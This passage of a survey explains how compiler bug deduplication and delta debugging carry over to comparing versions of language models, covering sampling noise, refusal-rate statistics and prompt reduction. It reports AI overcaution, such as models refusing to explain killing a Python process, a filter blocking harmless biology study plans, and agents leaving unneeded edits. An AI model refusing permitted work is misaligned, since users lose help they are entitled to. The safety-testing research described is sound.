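D3 needs access to the inside of the compiler, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed product. *De-duplicating silent compiler bugs via deep semantic representation* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes BLADE, a tool that avoids this problem by working from the test programs alone. It trains a model to tell programs that trigger failures from programs that don't, then uses interpretation methods to extract the information the model relies on. BLADE compares failures by that information,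 whereas earlier tools of this kind often relied on irrelevant details of syntax. It identified 36 per cent and 12 per cent more bugs than two such tools for the same number of tests, and its developers call it competitive with methods that look inside the compiler. Like any classifier, the model could plausibly rely on a construct that often occurs in failing programs but doesn't cause the failure, and two tests that share the construct might then look like duplicates.

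### When did the test begin to fail?

Compiler developers record each change to their code as a dated *commit* and keep every past version. If a test fails today but passed on an older version, some commit in between made it fail. *Bisection* finds that commit by binary search. The tester tries the version halfway between the good one and the bad one, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. Searching 1,000 commits takes about ten steps.

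Debuggers have used bisection for a long time, but Zhou and colleagues were the first to study it systematically as a way of recognising duplicate compiler bugs. They reason that failures which began with different commits should have different causes. In the first version of their method, a script tries a test on earlier major releases, from newest to oldest, until the test passes. It then bisects between that release and the failing one, building the compiler at each step. The distance between tests *a* and *b* is the time between their commits:

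*D*(*a*, *b*) = |*t*(*a*) − *t*(*b*)|

Here *t*(*a*) is the time of the commit that first made *a* fail, in whole seconds. FPF then ranks the tests.

On the 1,235 reduced tests for GCC 4.3.0, this simple method found 24 of the 29 bugs within 64 tests. Finding the last bug took 1,027 tests on average, only a little better than random order, mainly because the method wrongly merged different bugs. A single large commit can introduce several bugs, and a commit that changes a configuration setting can expose old bugs in unrelated parts of the compiler. All the tests that lead back to such a commit are at distance 0 from one another, so the ranking has no basis for placing a test for the second bug ahead of the hundredth test for the first.

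BugLens, the full method, adds the optimisations that each failure needs. It finds them with ddmin, as D3's delta debugging does, but from the other direction. Turning on optimisations one at a time doesn't always reproduce a bug, because a level such as `-O1` also enables some basic ones that have no switch of their own. BugLens therefore leaves the level on and turns off as many of the others as it can. It describes each test by *n* + 1 entries, one for the optimisation level and one for each of the compiler's *n* optimisations, marked as needed or not. If *k* entries differ between two tests, the distance becomes:

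*D*(*a*, *b*) = |*t*(*a*) − *t*(*b*)| + *k*/(*n* + 1)

The new term is never more than 1. The time difference is a whole number of seconds, so it's at least 1 for any two commits with different timestamps, and usually thousands or millions. Suppose tests P and Q began to fail with the same commit, but P needs only `-ftree-fre` and Q only a function-inlining optimisation. With 99 optimisations, two of the 100 entries differ, so the distance is 0.02. Test R needs the same optimisation as P but began to fail with a commit made an hour later, so its distance from P is 3,600. If FPF starts with P, it lists R next and Q last.

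In effect, the optimisation term only separates tests that share a commit. FPF lists one test for every commit first, and the term decides the order of the rest. The term repairs some wrong merges but can't repair a wrong split. A flaw may exist for years before later commits make it reachable by different programs. The tests for it then lead back to different commits, and the time difference keeps them apart even if they all need the same optimisation.

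| Ranking of the GCC 4.3.0 tests | Bugs seen in the first 100 tests | Tests needed to see all 29 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Function coverage (Tamer, the 2013 method) | 22 | 490 |
| D3 | 25 | 453 |
| Bisection alone | 24 | 1,027 |
| BugLens | 27 | 176 |
| BugLens, unreduced tests | 21 | 658 |

Over five collections from GCC and LLVM, BugLens saved an average of 33.56 per cent of the reading needed to reach each bug compared with Tamer, and 10.68 per cent compared with D3. The saving over D3 averaged 6.75 tests per bug, but about three-quarters of the total across all 54 measurements came from one bug in GCC 4.3.0. Readers reached the 28th bug there after 128 tests with BugLens and 133 with D3, but the 29th after 176 with BugLens and 453 with D3. Without that last gap, the average saving would be under two tests per bug. For a reader who stops early, BugLens and D3 are about equally good, and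 the stronger argument for BugLens is that it's much simpler to build.

The number of bugs in a collection is also less certain than these figures suggest. D3's developers and Zhou's group both used a collection of 647 failing tests for GCC 4.4.0, but D3's developers counted 20 bugs in it and Zhou's group counted 11. With D3's ranking, reaching the last bug took 403 tests under the first count and 18 under the second. Zhou's group says it checked the earlier labels by hand, which may explain the change. For the new GCC 13.1.0 collection, the group treated tests as duplicates if the same later commit fixed them. This method searches the same history in the other direction, and a large commit that fixes two bugs would make them look like one, just as a large commit that introduces two does.

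### What bisection requires

Bisection requires the compiler's version history, which outsiders don't have for a closed compiler. The bug must also be a *regression*, meaning that some earlier version handled the test correctly. A bug present since the first version leaves no good version to start from, but Zhou and colleagues consider such bugs rare in mature compilers. Developers label most of GCC's wrong-code bugs as regressions, and Zhou and colleagues found no bug in several major studies of compiler testing that had persisted throughout a compiler's history. This evidence is less reassuring for young compilers. Similarly, model developers could look for the training stage at which a behaviour began only if they had saved the intermediate versions.

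Building old compilers takes time, and in the worst case each test needs its own series of builds. In practice, duplicates need many of the same versions, so the researchers stored every build and reused it. The 1,235 tests for GCC 4.3.0 needed 569 builds, or about 0.5 per test, while the 42 tests for GCC 13.1.0 needed 211, or about five per test. The method therefore needs the fewest builds per test where duplicates are most numerous.

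Tests of some intermediate versions may also be inconclusive. In one case, a program that exposed a wrong-code bug made several intermediate versions crash, so there was no way to tell whether they already had the bug. This happens more easily with long programs, because code unrelated to the bug under investigation can cause the crash.

### Reduce first, or deduplicate first?

The 2013 study advised reducing every test before ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend the opposite order:

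1. Bisect the original tests and rank them.
2. Select as many from the top as the developers can handle, and reduce only those.
3. Report them and wait for the fixes.
4. Run all the remaining tests on the repaired compiler, discard those that now pass, and start again with the rest.

The two recommendations rely on different signals. Irrelevant code in a test dominates distances based on text or coverage. Bisection identifies only the version where the test began to fail, so irrelevant code doesn't affect the answer unless it changes the test's result on one of the versions in between.

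BugLens's ranking was less effective on the GCC 4.3.0 tests when they had not been reduced. The first 100 unreduced tests in its ranking showed 21 bugs, compared with 27 for the reduced tests and 10 for unreduced tests in random order. Seeing all 29 bugs took 658 unreduced tests, nearly four times as many as after reduction but 41 per cent fewer than in random order. On the smaller GCC 13.1.0 collection, reduction made almost no difference. Readers saw all seven bugs after 9.8 tests without it and 9.3 with it.

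C-Reduce took 12 minutes on average to reduce a wrong-code test in 2012. At that rate, 1,235 tests would take about ten days on one machine, and 100 would take 20 hours. A team that will read only 100 tests can therefore save nine days by deduplicating before reducing, but it will see about six fewer bugs in this round. It may still find those bugs in step 4 if developers fix the reported ones promptly. If fixes take years, as with many of GCC's bugs, the duplicates remain among the tests, and the argument for reducing everything first is stronger.

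Slippage, where reduction turns a test for one bug into a test for another, is also a reason to deduplicate before reducing, because no rare bug can then be lost this way before the ranking. The team can bisect each reduced test again to check whether it still leads to the same commit as the original.

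## What counts as a difference between two versions of a language model?

Reduction, ranking and bisection all start from a failure that a script can recognise. Compilers make this easy because their output is repeatable, a language standard shows which output is wrong, and the symptom can be matched exactly. Language models have none of these properties. For example, a model that has begun to flatter its users may do so in thousands of different wordings, which makes the symptom hard to match. *CASPER* (2026) summarises a case study by Ma and colleagues that lists similar problems, along with models' sensitivity to how a prompt is worded.

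A developer with two versions of a model has to choose whether to compare the exact text of their answers, a property that a judge assigns to each answer (such as refusal, flattery or tool use), or the rate at which that property occurs over many samples.

### Exact text

A language model writes one token at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), two models at temperature 0.7 each gave a new answer on almost every run of the same prompt. At that setting, comparing exact text would therefore show a disagreement on nearly every prompt, even between two copies of the same model.

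Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text occurred 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time.

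The variation came from the server, which processes several users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is occasionally enough to change the most probable token. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

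Even if each version always gave the same answer to the same prompt, exact comparison would not give the developer a useful list of differences. The new version has different parameters, and one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. The list would mix minor changes, such as "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York", with important ones, such as a refusal that had disappeared. Exact comparison is better suited to detecting whether a model has changed at all, which the developer already knows. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this detection as a statistical test for an outside user who can only send prompts to a company's model.

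### A judged property

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends looking for breaches of constraints, such as new factual errors or weakened refusals, and ignoring differences in wording. A person or, more often, another language model labels each answer, and only a change of label counts as a disagreement.

The result then depends on how the tester defines the property. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 prompts that test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The newer model's accuracy was 3.9 percentage points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring, which forgives small departures from the required format. Users whose software reads the answers would call this a regression, though people reading the answers themselves might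 never notice it.

Labels also vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, with every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature 0, 5 to 12 per cent did. These figures overstate how often two single runs would differ, because a prompt counts even if only one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. Some of the variation comes from the judge, which was responsible for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed for one model at temperature 0. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable is least clear there.

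### Negative flips

Researchers compared model versions by a judged property before chatbots were common. For a classifier, the property is whether the answer is correct. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a *negative flip* as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the *negative flip rate* as the share of all inputs on which this happens. Suppose an old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one 720. The new model may have corrected 20 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, or corrected 80 and introduced 60. Its accuracy is 72 per cent in both cases, but the negative flip rate is 0 in the first and 6 per cent in the second.

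*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that earlier work found many negative flips even between two models that differed only in their random seed. *MUSCLE* (2024) extended the measurement to language models and found negative flip rates above 60 per cent in some cases. Negative flips were more common when the update brought a smaller improvement.

A count of flips usually compares one answer from each version, so it includes noise as well as real change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 questions ten times each, to find the questions on which accuracy had shifted by more than sampling would explain. Comparing single answers at temperature 0 flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 that had.

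### Rates over repeated samples

Xu and Wu took the repetition further, asking each of three successive OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Every pair of models showed both reliable gains and reliable losses on each of three benchmarks. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but results were reliably worse on 6 per cent of the problems.

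They also checked what a tester would have seen from a single answer per question. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers flipped from right to wrong. Of these, 87 were on questions where performance had reliably dropped, 26 were on questions where the two versions performed about equally, and eight were on questions where performance had improved. The other 54 remained unclear even with 50 samples. Single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. The researchers had chosen benchmarks on which the models were often right only some of the time, so everyday prompts may show fewer changes.

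The tester can also measure a rate over a group of related prompts. Ma and colleagues recommended such groups, which they called slices, because a single prompt is too noisy and an average over all prompts hides too much.

### Comparing a version with itself

The *same-model baseline* shows how much difference to expect when the model hasn't changed. The developer runs the old version twice on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, and counts the disagreements. Suppose the old and new versions receive different refusal labels on 300 of 4,000 prompts, and two runs of the old version differ on 220. Most of the 300 disagreements would then have appeared without any update. Finding which prompts account for the other 80 or so requires more samples.

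Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself the "null test". He ran it on 40 configurations of two small open models, using 180 questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between two samples of the same model. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar check, in which its test compared ten models with their own outputs under different random seeds. The test raised no false alarms for nine of the models and had a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent for the other.

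A baseline measures only the variation caused by conditions that differ between its two runs. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model on different servers could be about 3 points apart, a difference that two runs on one server would not show.

Whether two versions appear to differ can depend on the settings used to test them. One experiment compared a model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their rates of acceptable answers to the same questions differed by 1.2 percentage points, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the rates differed by 30.4 points. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful advice had no effect.

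### One test, worked through

Suppose the developer decides in advance to test whether the new version more often refuses a harmless kind of request, such as questions about household chemicals. Version A refuses 2 of 200 samples (1 per cent) and version B refuses 10 of 200 (5 per cent), a difference of 4 percentage points.

The *standard error* measures how far that difference would typically stray from zero by chance if the two versions had the same true rate. The best estimate of the shared rate is 12 refusals in 400 samples, or 0.03, which gives:

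standard error = √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.017

*z* = 0.04 / 0.017 ≈ 2.3

If the two rates were equal, a *z* value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so by convention it counts as significant. A value of 2.3 or more in either direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation is rough with only 12 refusals. Fisher's exact test, which Xu and Wu used, gives about 3.6 per cent, so there is some evidence of a change, but it is not strong.

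The result also holds only if the developer chose the question before seeing the answers and the samples are independent. Someone who checks 50 kinds of request and reports the largest gap will often find a *z* of 2.3 by luck, so they need to correct for the number of tests. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts are weaker evidence than answers to 200 different prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings, but he treated the question, not the wording, as the unit in his calculations.

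Many of the changes that matter for safety are much rarer. Suppose the old version complies with a certain dangerous request 0.1 per cent of the time and the new version 0.3 per cent. With 200 samples from each, there is a 45 per cent chance that neither version complies even once. Kaplan gives a rule for the smallest change that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Setting this equal to the difference of 0.002 gives the number of samples needed from each version:

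*n* = 2.8² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.002² ≈ 7,800

The developer would then expect about 8 dangerous answers from the old version and 23 from the new one, and would still have a one in five chance of missing the change. Reducing that chance to one in ten takes about 10,500 samples per version.

The judge's mistakes increase the required sample size further. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 500, it adds about 16 false cases to each version's count. These cancel out on average when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but they add noise, which roughly doubles the required sample to 15,600 per version. That sample covers only one behaviour, which the developer had already thought to test.

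With enough samples, a statistical test will detect changes too small to matter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) therefore defines a behavioural shift as a change that exceeds a threshold set for the metric and its use, such as 10 percentage points. That threshold may suit a drop in accuracy, but it would be far too high for a rise in dangerous answers.

### Searching for prompts on which models diverge

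The developer may not know which behaviours to test. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for prompts on which 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI behave differently. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that can't fully satisfy both values, then two variants in which the user leans heavily towards one of them. In one example, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 usable prompts, about 300,000 of which were distinct enough to elicit different behaviour.

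For each prompt, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). A language model then placed the 12 models' answers on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two scales' standard deviations. If six models are at 1 and six are at 4 on that scale, the score is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. At least one pair of models diverged significantly on over 220,000 of the 300,000 prompts, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often the models differ in ordinary use. Some of the spread may be the run-to-run variation that a same-model baseline measures.

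One study tested whether a company's published rules could define correct behaviour for its language models, as the C standard does for compilers. Three judge models assessed whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The judges found that all five models broke the rules on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen prompts and on 5.1 per cent of prompts where the five disagreed strongly. Disagreement therefore helps to find prompts for which the rules are contradictory or unclear.

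But the rules often don't determine which answer is wrong. Any two judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some offered other safety advice, but the judges passed them all.

Comparing models can also miss a fault they all share. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the judges considered a breach of the Model Spec's rule that no topic is off limits. A majority vote among the models would have counted the refusal as correct. Voting works for compilers because unrelated compilers seldom make the same mistake, but models from one company share much of their training and so may share mistakes.

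To remove near-duplicate prompts, Zhang and colleagues converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then selected prompts with the same greedy procedure as furthest point first. For the high-disagreement prompts, they multiplied each distance by the prompt's disagreement score and stopped when the largest product fell to 0.8. A prompt with a score of 2 therefore had to be at least 0.4 from the nearest prompt already chosen, and one with a score of 1.6 at least 0.5. Among similar prompts, this favours the ones the models disagree on most. They preferred this method to clustering because it keeps outliers.

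The selection left 43,960 prompts on which the 12 models disagreed strongly, and 9,245 on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet did. Many of the disagreements between those two probably share a cause. On biological topics, the researchers attribute the differences mainly to a filter on Claude 4 Opus that blocks content related to biological weapons. The filter also blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Embeddings can show that two prompts have nearly the same meaning, but a single filter can block many prompts that have little else in common.

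## Can a prompt be reduced as a program can?

Suppose the old version of the developer's model refuses a 60-word prompt and the new version answers it, and the reviewer wants to know which words cause the difference. The reviewer could try ddmin, which needs only a sequence of elements and a check. But a compiler rejects most broken programs, whereas a language model replies to almost any string of words, so the reviewer gets no error message when a deletion turns the prompt into nonsense. Answers also vary from run to run, so one answer from each version can't show whether they still differ on a shorter prompt.

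### Choosing what to delete

The elements can be tokens, words, sentences, conversation turns, or *few-shot examples*, which are worked examples that show the model what to do. *SkillReducer* (2026) deletes clauses from the descriptions that tell an AI agent when to use a set of instructions, and keeps a deletion if the agent still picks the right set.

Deleting large elements, such as whole turns, takes fewer tests and leaves readable text. A long conversation may contain many turns that can be deleted in one step. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often did about as well on real conversations without the full history, and sometimes needed none of their own earlier replies. That result is about answer quality, as judged by another model. A turn that adds nothing to quality could still make the new version drop a refusal.

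A reducer can remove whole turns from a prompt first, then sentences from the remaining turns, and finally words. Hierarchical delta debugging works through the levels of a program in the same way.

### How many answers per candidate

For each candidate prompt, the check can collect several answers from both the old and new versions, label each answer as a refusal or not, and accept the candidate only if the old version refuses often enough and the new one complies often enough.

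Suppose A refuses the original prompt 90 per cent of the time and B complies 90 per cent of the time. A good candidate keeps both rates. A weakened one still makes A refuse 90 per cent of the time, but B now complies only half the time. If the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that each candidate passes:

| Answers from each version | Refusals needed from A, and compliances from B | Good candidate passes | Weakened candidate passes | Answers for 60 candidates |
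|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 45% | 120 |
| 5 | 4 | 84% | 17% | 600 |
| 20 | 15 | 98% | 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 40 | 30 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 4,800 |

A 2 per cent error rate adds up during a reduction, because the reducer tests many candidates and builds on every one it accepts. If all 60 candidates were weakened ones, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^60, or 71 per cent. With 40 answers from each version, that chance would be about 6 per cent. To choose the number of samples, the developer decides which drop in the rates would be unacceptable, estimates how many candidates the reduction will try, and takes enough samples to keep the error rate multiplied by the number of candidates small.

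Valle and colleagues, who reduced tests for lifts and robots, compare each candidate's failure rate with that of the original input instead of with a fixed threshold. By default they run a candidate 30 times and count only failures of the same kind as the original. They accept a candidate if the *odds ratio* is below 1.68, or if it fails significantly more often than the original. If the original fails in 27 of 30 runs, its odds of failing are 27 to 3, or 9. A candidate that fails in 26 runs has odds of 6.5 and a ratio of 1.4, so they accept it. One that fails in 25 has odds of 5 and a ratio of 1.8, so they reject it.

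The limit on the odds ratio matters because a check that accepted every candidate without a statistically significant drop in failure rate would become more lenient with fewer samples. With five runs each, for example, an original that always fails and a candidate that fails twice don't differ significantly (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.17).

Valle's group also found that reduced tests often failed more reliably than the originals, because reduction had removed parts that introduced random effects. Tratt often saw the opposite. His lenient check probably explains much of the difference, although the systems were also very different.

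### What one reduction costs

If one reduction tests 60 candidates with 20 answers from each of the two versions, it takes 60 × 20 × 2 = 2,400 answers, and the judge has to label each of them. In the earlier example, the versions received different labels on 300 of 4,000 prompts. Reducing all 300 would take 720,000 answers, 90 times the 8,000 used to find the disagreements.

Stopping early avoids much of this work. If A must refuse 15 times out of 20, the check can reject a candidate as soon as A has complied six times, without querying B. Suppose A complies every time on 45 of the 60 candidates, because the deleted text contained whatever made it refuse. Those take 6 answers each and the other 15 take at most 40 each, so the reduction needs at most 870 answers instead of 2,400. At that rate, 300 reductions could still take about 260,000 answers, so the developer would probably reduce only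 a few prompts from each suspected cause.

### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to *overrefusal*, where a model refuses a harmless request because it looks dangerous. The tool works on one model at a time and needs only that model's answers.

1. Split the refused prompt into sentences and try removing one block of them at a time.
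2. Send what remains to the model once, at temperature 0, and let a small judge model decide whether the answer is a refusal. If it is, the shorter prompt replaces the longer one.
3. When one sentence is left, split it into words and continue.
4. Stop when removing any remaining word would end the refusal.

A model refused to explain how to "kill a python process running in the background", and DDOR reduced the request to the word "kill". Replacing it with "terminate" produced a helpful answer.

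The DDOR experiments covered GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and four open models. Reducing a prompt took about 11 queries on average for XSTest, a set of short handwritten prompts, and 18 for OR-Bench, whose prompts average 18 words. Testing 18 candidates on two versions, with 20 answers from each, would take about 700 answers. DDOR can use one answer per candidate partly because it needs only some trigger, so a wrong step merely produces a poor one. But Larsen found in repeated runs that temperature 0 doesn't make labels stable.

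The judge is another source of error. Three safety experts labelled 400 answers from the reductions and disagreed with the judge on six, all of which it had wrongly called refusals. Six errors among the 200 answers it called refusals is a low rate, but a reducer keeps the candidates that the judge labels as refusals, so it can select for the judge's mistakes. Sampling again doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

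To test whether the fragments mattered, the researchers had a model rewrite only the fragment in each refused prompt. This ended 86 per cent of the refusals on XSTest and 52 per cent on OR-Bench. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 64 per cent on OR-Bench but changed the meaning more. Where rewriting the fragment did not end the refusal, the rest of the prompt may have contained another trigger, because ddmin returns only one. The researchers describe the fragment it returns as a sufficient trigger, which need not be the only cause.

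### Shortening few-shot examples

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, asked how much of a few-shot prompt a model needs to give the same output. Their tool, DD-FSM, also treats the model as a black box. The 1,749-character prompt showed how to turn a request for a Python function into a list of labelled constraints and a logical formula. After each deletion, the tool ran the model on two further pairs of requests and compared the resulting formulas with those from the full prompt.

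DD-FSM uses three outcomes, like the original ddmin. A candidate *preserves* the behaviour if both sets of formulas match and match again on a second run. It *loses* the behaviour if the model fails to produce the expected formulas at all. It is *unresolved* if the formulas don't match, or if they match but the second run doesn't repeat the match. DD-FSM keeps a deletion only if the candidate preserves the behaviour.

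On average, 65 per cent of the prompt characters could be removed across six open models, each run at two temperatures. The figure ranged from 38 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, both at temperature 0. Notes on how one example related to the next were the easiest to remove, while labels such as "P1" and "C1" were kept more often.

The researchers then ran each reduced prompt ten more times. At temperature 0, four of the six models matched the full-prompt output every time, and at 0.5 only three did. A second run catches only some unreliable candidates, since one that matches 80 per cent of the time will pass two runs 64 per cent of the time. The researchers also used only two test inquiries, so other requests might need parts of the example that these two didn't.

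Some reduced prompts worked only for the model that had produced them. Qwen-2.5-32b at temperature 0 gave the right output in all ten runs with its own reduced prompt, but none of the other five models could use it. Two versions of one model are presumably more alike than models from different companies, but a reduced prompt could still work for only one of them. A reducer that checks only version B may end with a prompt that makes A respond quite differently from before, so it needs to check both versions.

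### When the reduced text means nothing

A reducer deletes any text that isn't needed to reproduce the model's behavior, and what remains may not be something a person would write. The 994 fragments that DDOR extracted from GPT-5's refusals include "some questionable methods taxes?" and "cover security cameras activities?". A reviewer can't easily say whether a model should refuse these.

This objection predates chatbots. Feng and colleagues reported in 2018 that models often gave the same answer after an input was shortened to unnatural text. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, found a related problem in models that label computer code as vulnerable or safe. They shortened vulnerable programs for as long as the model's label stayed the same and the code still compiled. They then used an ordinary bug checker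 to check whether the vulnerability remained. They could shorten more than 85 per cent of the programs. The models had found well over 90 per cent of the vulnerable programs, but that figure fell to around 60 per cent when a detection counted only if the shortened program still contained the original bug.

The researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned accidental features of the training data. One could object that the shortened programs were unlike anything in that data, so the verdicts on them are weak evidence of how the models handle whole programs. In either case, what triggers the behaviour in a shortened input may not be what triggers it in the original.

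In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), few-shot prompts often worked as well or better after parts were cut out, even though they no longer read as normal language. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), several models solved mathematical problems more accurately from strings that people found hard to read than from prompts cut down to their most influential tokens. Those shortened prompts were more readable because they kept the original keywords and word order. An unreadable fragment therefore isn't necessarily an accident of the search, since the model may be using information in text that looks meaningless to a reviewer.

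DDOR's results suggest how much a fragment's context matters. The researchers had a language model write new, harmless prompts containing the fragments and used two other models to filter out any that were dangerous. Qwen3-30b had refused each fragment on its own, but it refused only 30 per cent of the new prompts that contained one fragment and 38 per cent of those that contained two. Context can also make a refusal wrong. DDOR reduced a request for a misleading email "for a security awareness training exercise" to "create misleading", which removed the harmless purpose, so refusing the fragment is easier to defend than refusing the original request.

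Undefined behaviour causes much the same problem in C, but C-Reduce can call a checker to detect it, and prompts have no such checker.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

One reply to the objection is to have a language model propose shorter wordings and keep the check unchanged. The email request might become "How do I write a fake phishing email for staff training?", which is short, natural and still harmless. LPR and PROJ already reduce programs this way.

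*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) gives indirect evidence that rewriting keeps more of what matters than deletion does. It shortened the growing record of an agent's work to save money. Simple deletion did worse than every version that used a language model, lowering the share of tasks completed by 7 per cent and increasing the number of steps by 14 per cent. The evidence is indirect because the aim was to keep the agent working well.

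Rewriting requires a model call for every proposal, and *AutoDiDact* (2026) notes that these calls add up when a tester has thousands of inputs. A rewrite can also add words that were not in the user's prompt, and those words may cause the disagreement. The developer can check for this by changing only the suspected phrase in the original prompt, as DDOR's repair step does. If A stops refusing, or B starts to, the phrase matters in a prompt that somebody might really send. The reviewer can then read the original with the phrase marked instead of having to interpret a fragment.

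### Drifting to another difference

Slippage happens more easily with prompts than with compilers because two model versions usually differ in many ways. Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a dangerous chemical, set out as a table, and version A refuses while version B complies. If the reducer checks only whether the versions differ, it can delete the request for the chemical and keep the request for a table. A may then answer the shortened prompt with a table and B with a list, which still counts as a difference, so the reducer continues. The final report would describe a change in formatting and omit the lost refusal.

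Checking that A refuses and B complies rules this out, but the reduction can still drift from one refusal to another. If the same prompt also asks for the full lyrics of a song, and A refuses that too, the reducer may delete the request about the chemical and keep the one about the lyrics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for DDOR, since different parts of a prompt can cause a refusal in different ways. The developer can narrow the check to "A refuses to give chemical instructions and B gives them". A narrower check needs a more capable judge, and it may reject a good reduction in which A refuses for the same reason but words the refusal vaguely.

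The developer should write the check from the original pair of answers before the reduction starts, and test the final prompt against the same check. Keeping the original prompt also lets the reviewer see what the reducer removed.

### Long agent transcripts

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands and editing files. A record of its work can contain more than a hundred steps, so reduction is more useful here than on an 18-word question. The elements to remove are steps, and the check replays the ones that remain.

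In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) shortened the records of 298 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix faults in software projects. A second language model read each record and proposed the steps to keep. The researchers replayed the commands and edits from those steps in a fresh copy of the project, let the agent continue until it stopped, and ran the project's tests. They accepted the shorter record only if exactly the same tests failed as before.

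Reduction cut the median failed record from 129 steps to 8, and 79 per cent of the records could be shortened. In one case, the full record had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The first two proposed reductions, of 8 and 12 steps, failed only 5 of those tests, so the replay rejected them. A different set of 12 steps failed all 14. A check that tested only whether the attempt failed would have accepted the first proposal.

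Even when the failing tests must match, the shortest failing record might be empty, because a project with an unfixed bug fails its tests even if the agent does nothing. In 5 of the 235 accepted records, the failure appeared without any edit by the agent. The other 230 kept at least one edit, though the failure may not depend on every edit that remains.

The replay was also better than reading at locating the faulty step. When the researchers planted a single known fault in successful records, a language model that read them named the right kind of fault among its guesses 99 per cent of the time, but picked the exact step only 37 per cent of the time. A model's account of where two versions diverged is therefore only a suggestion to a reviewer until someone reruns the steps.

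*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) reduces records of successful repairs to shorten the code that coding agents leave behind. Agents often keep edits from abandoned attempts. In one repair of the Linux kernel, the agent changed 21 lines when only three changes were necessary. TRIM first tries removing all the edits made between two test runs, then the edits to one file, then single edits. It removed 18 to 33 per cent of the changed lines, depending on the agent, and needed about half as many test runs as delta debugging because the record shows which edits belong together. Agents asked to shorten their own work broke it or made it longer in 4 to 45 per cent of cases.

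Both studies reduced the work of one agent. To compare two versions, the developer could give both the same shortened history and sample what each does next. This avoids replaying a whole task 20 times for each candidate, but it finds only differences in the next step. If B goes wrong 30 steps after the versions first diverged, the developer has to let both run on from the point of divergence, which takes more compute.

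## How are thousands of model differences grouped into a short list of changes?

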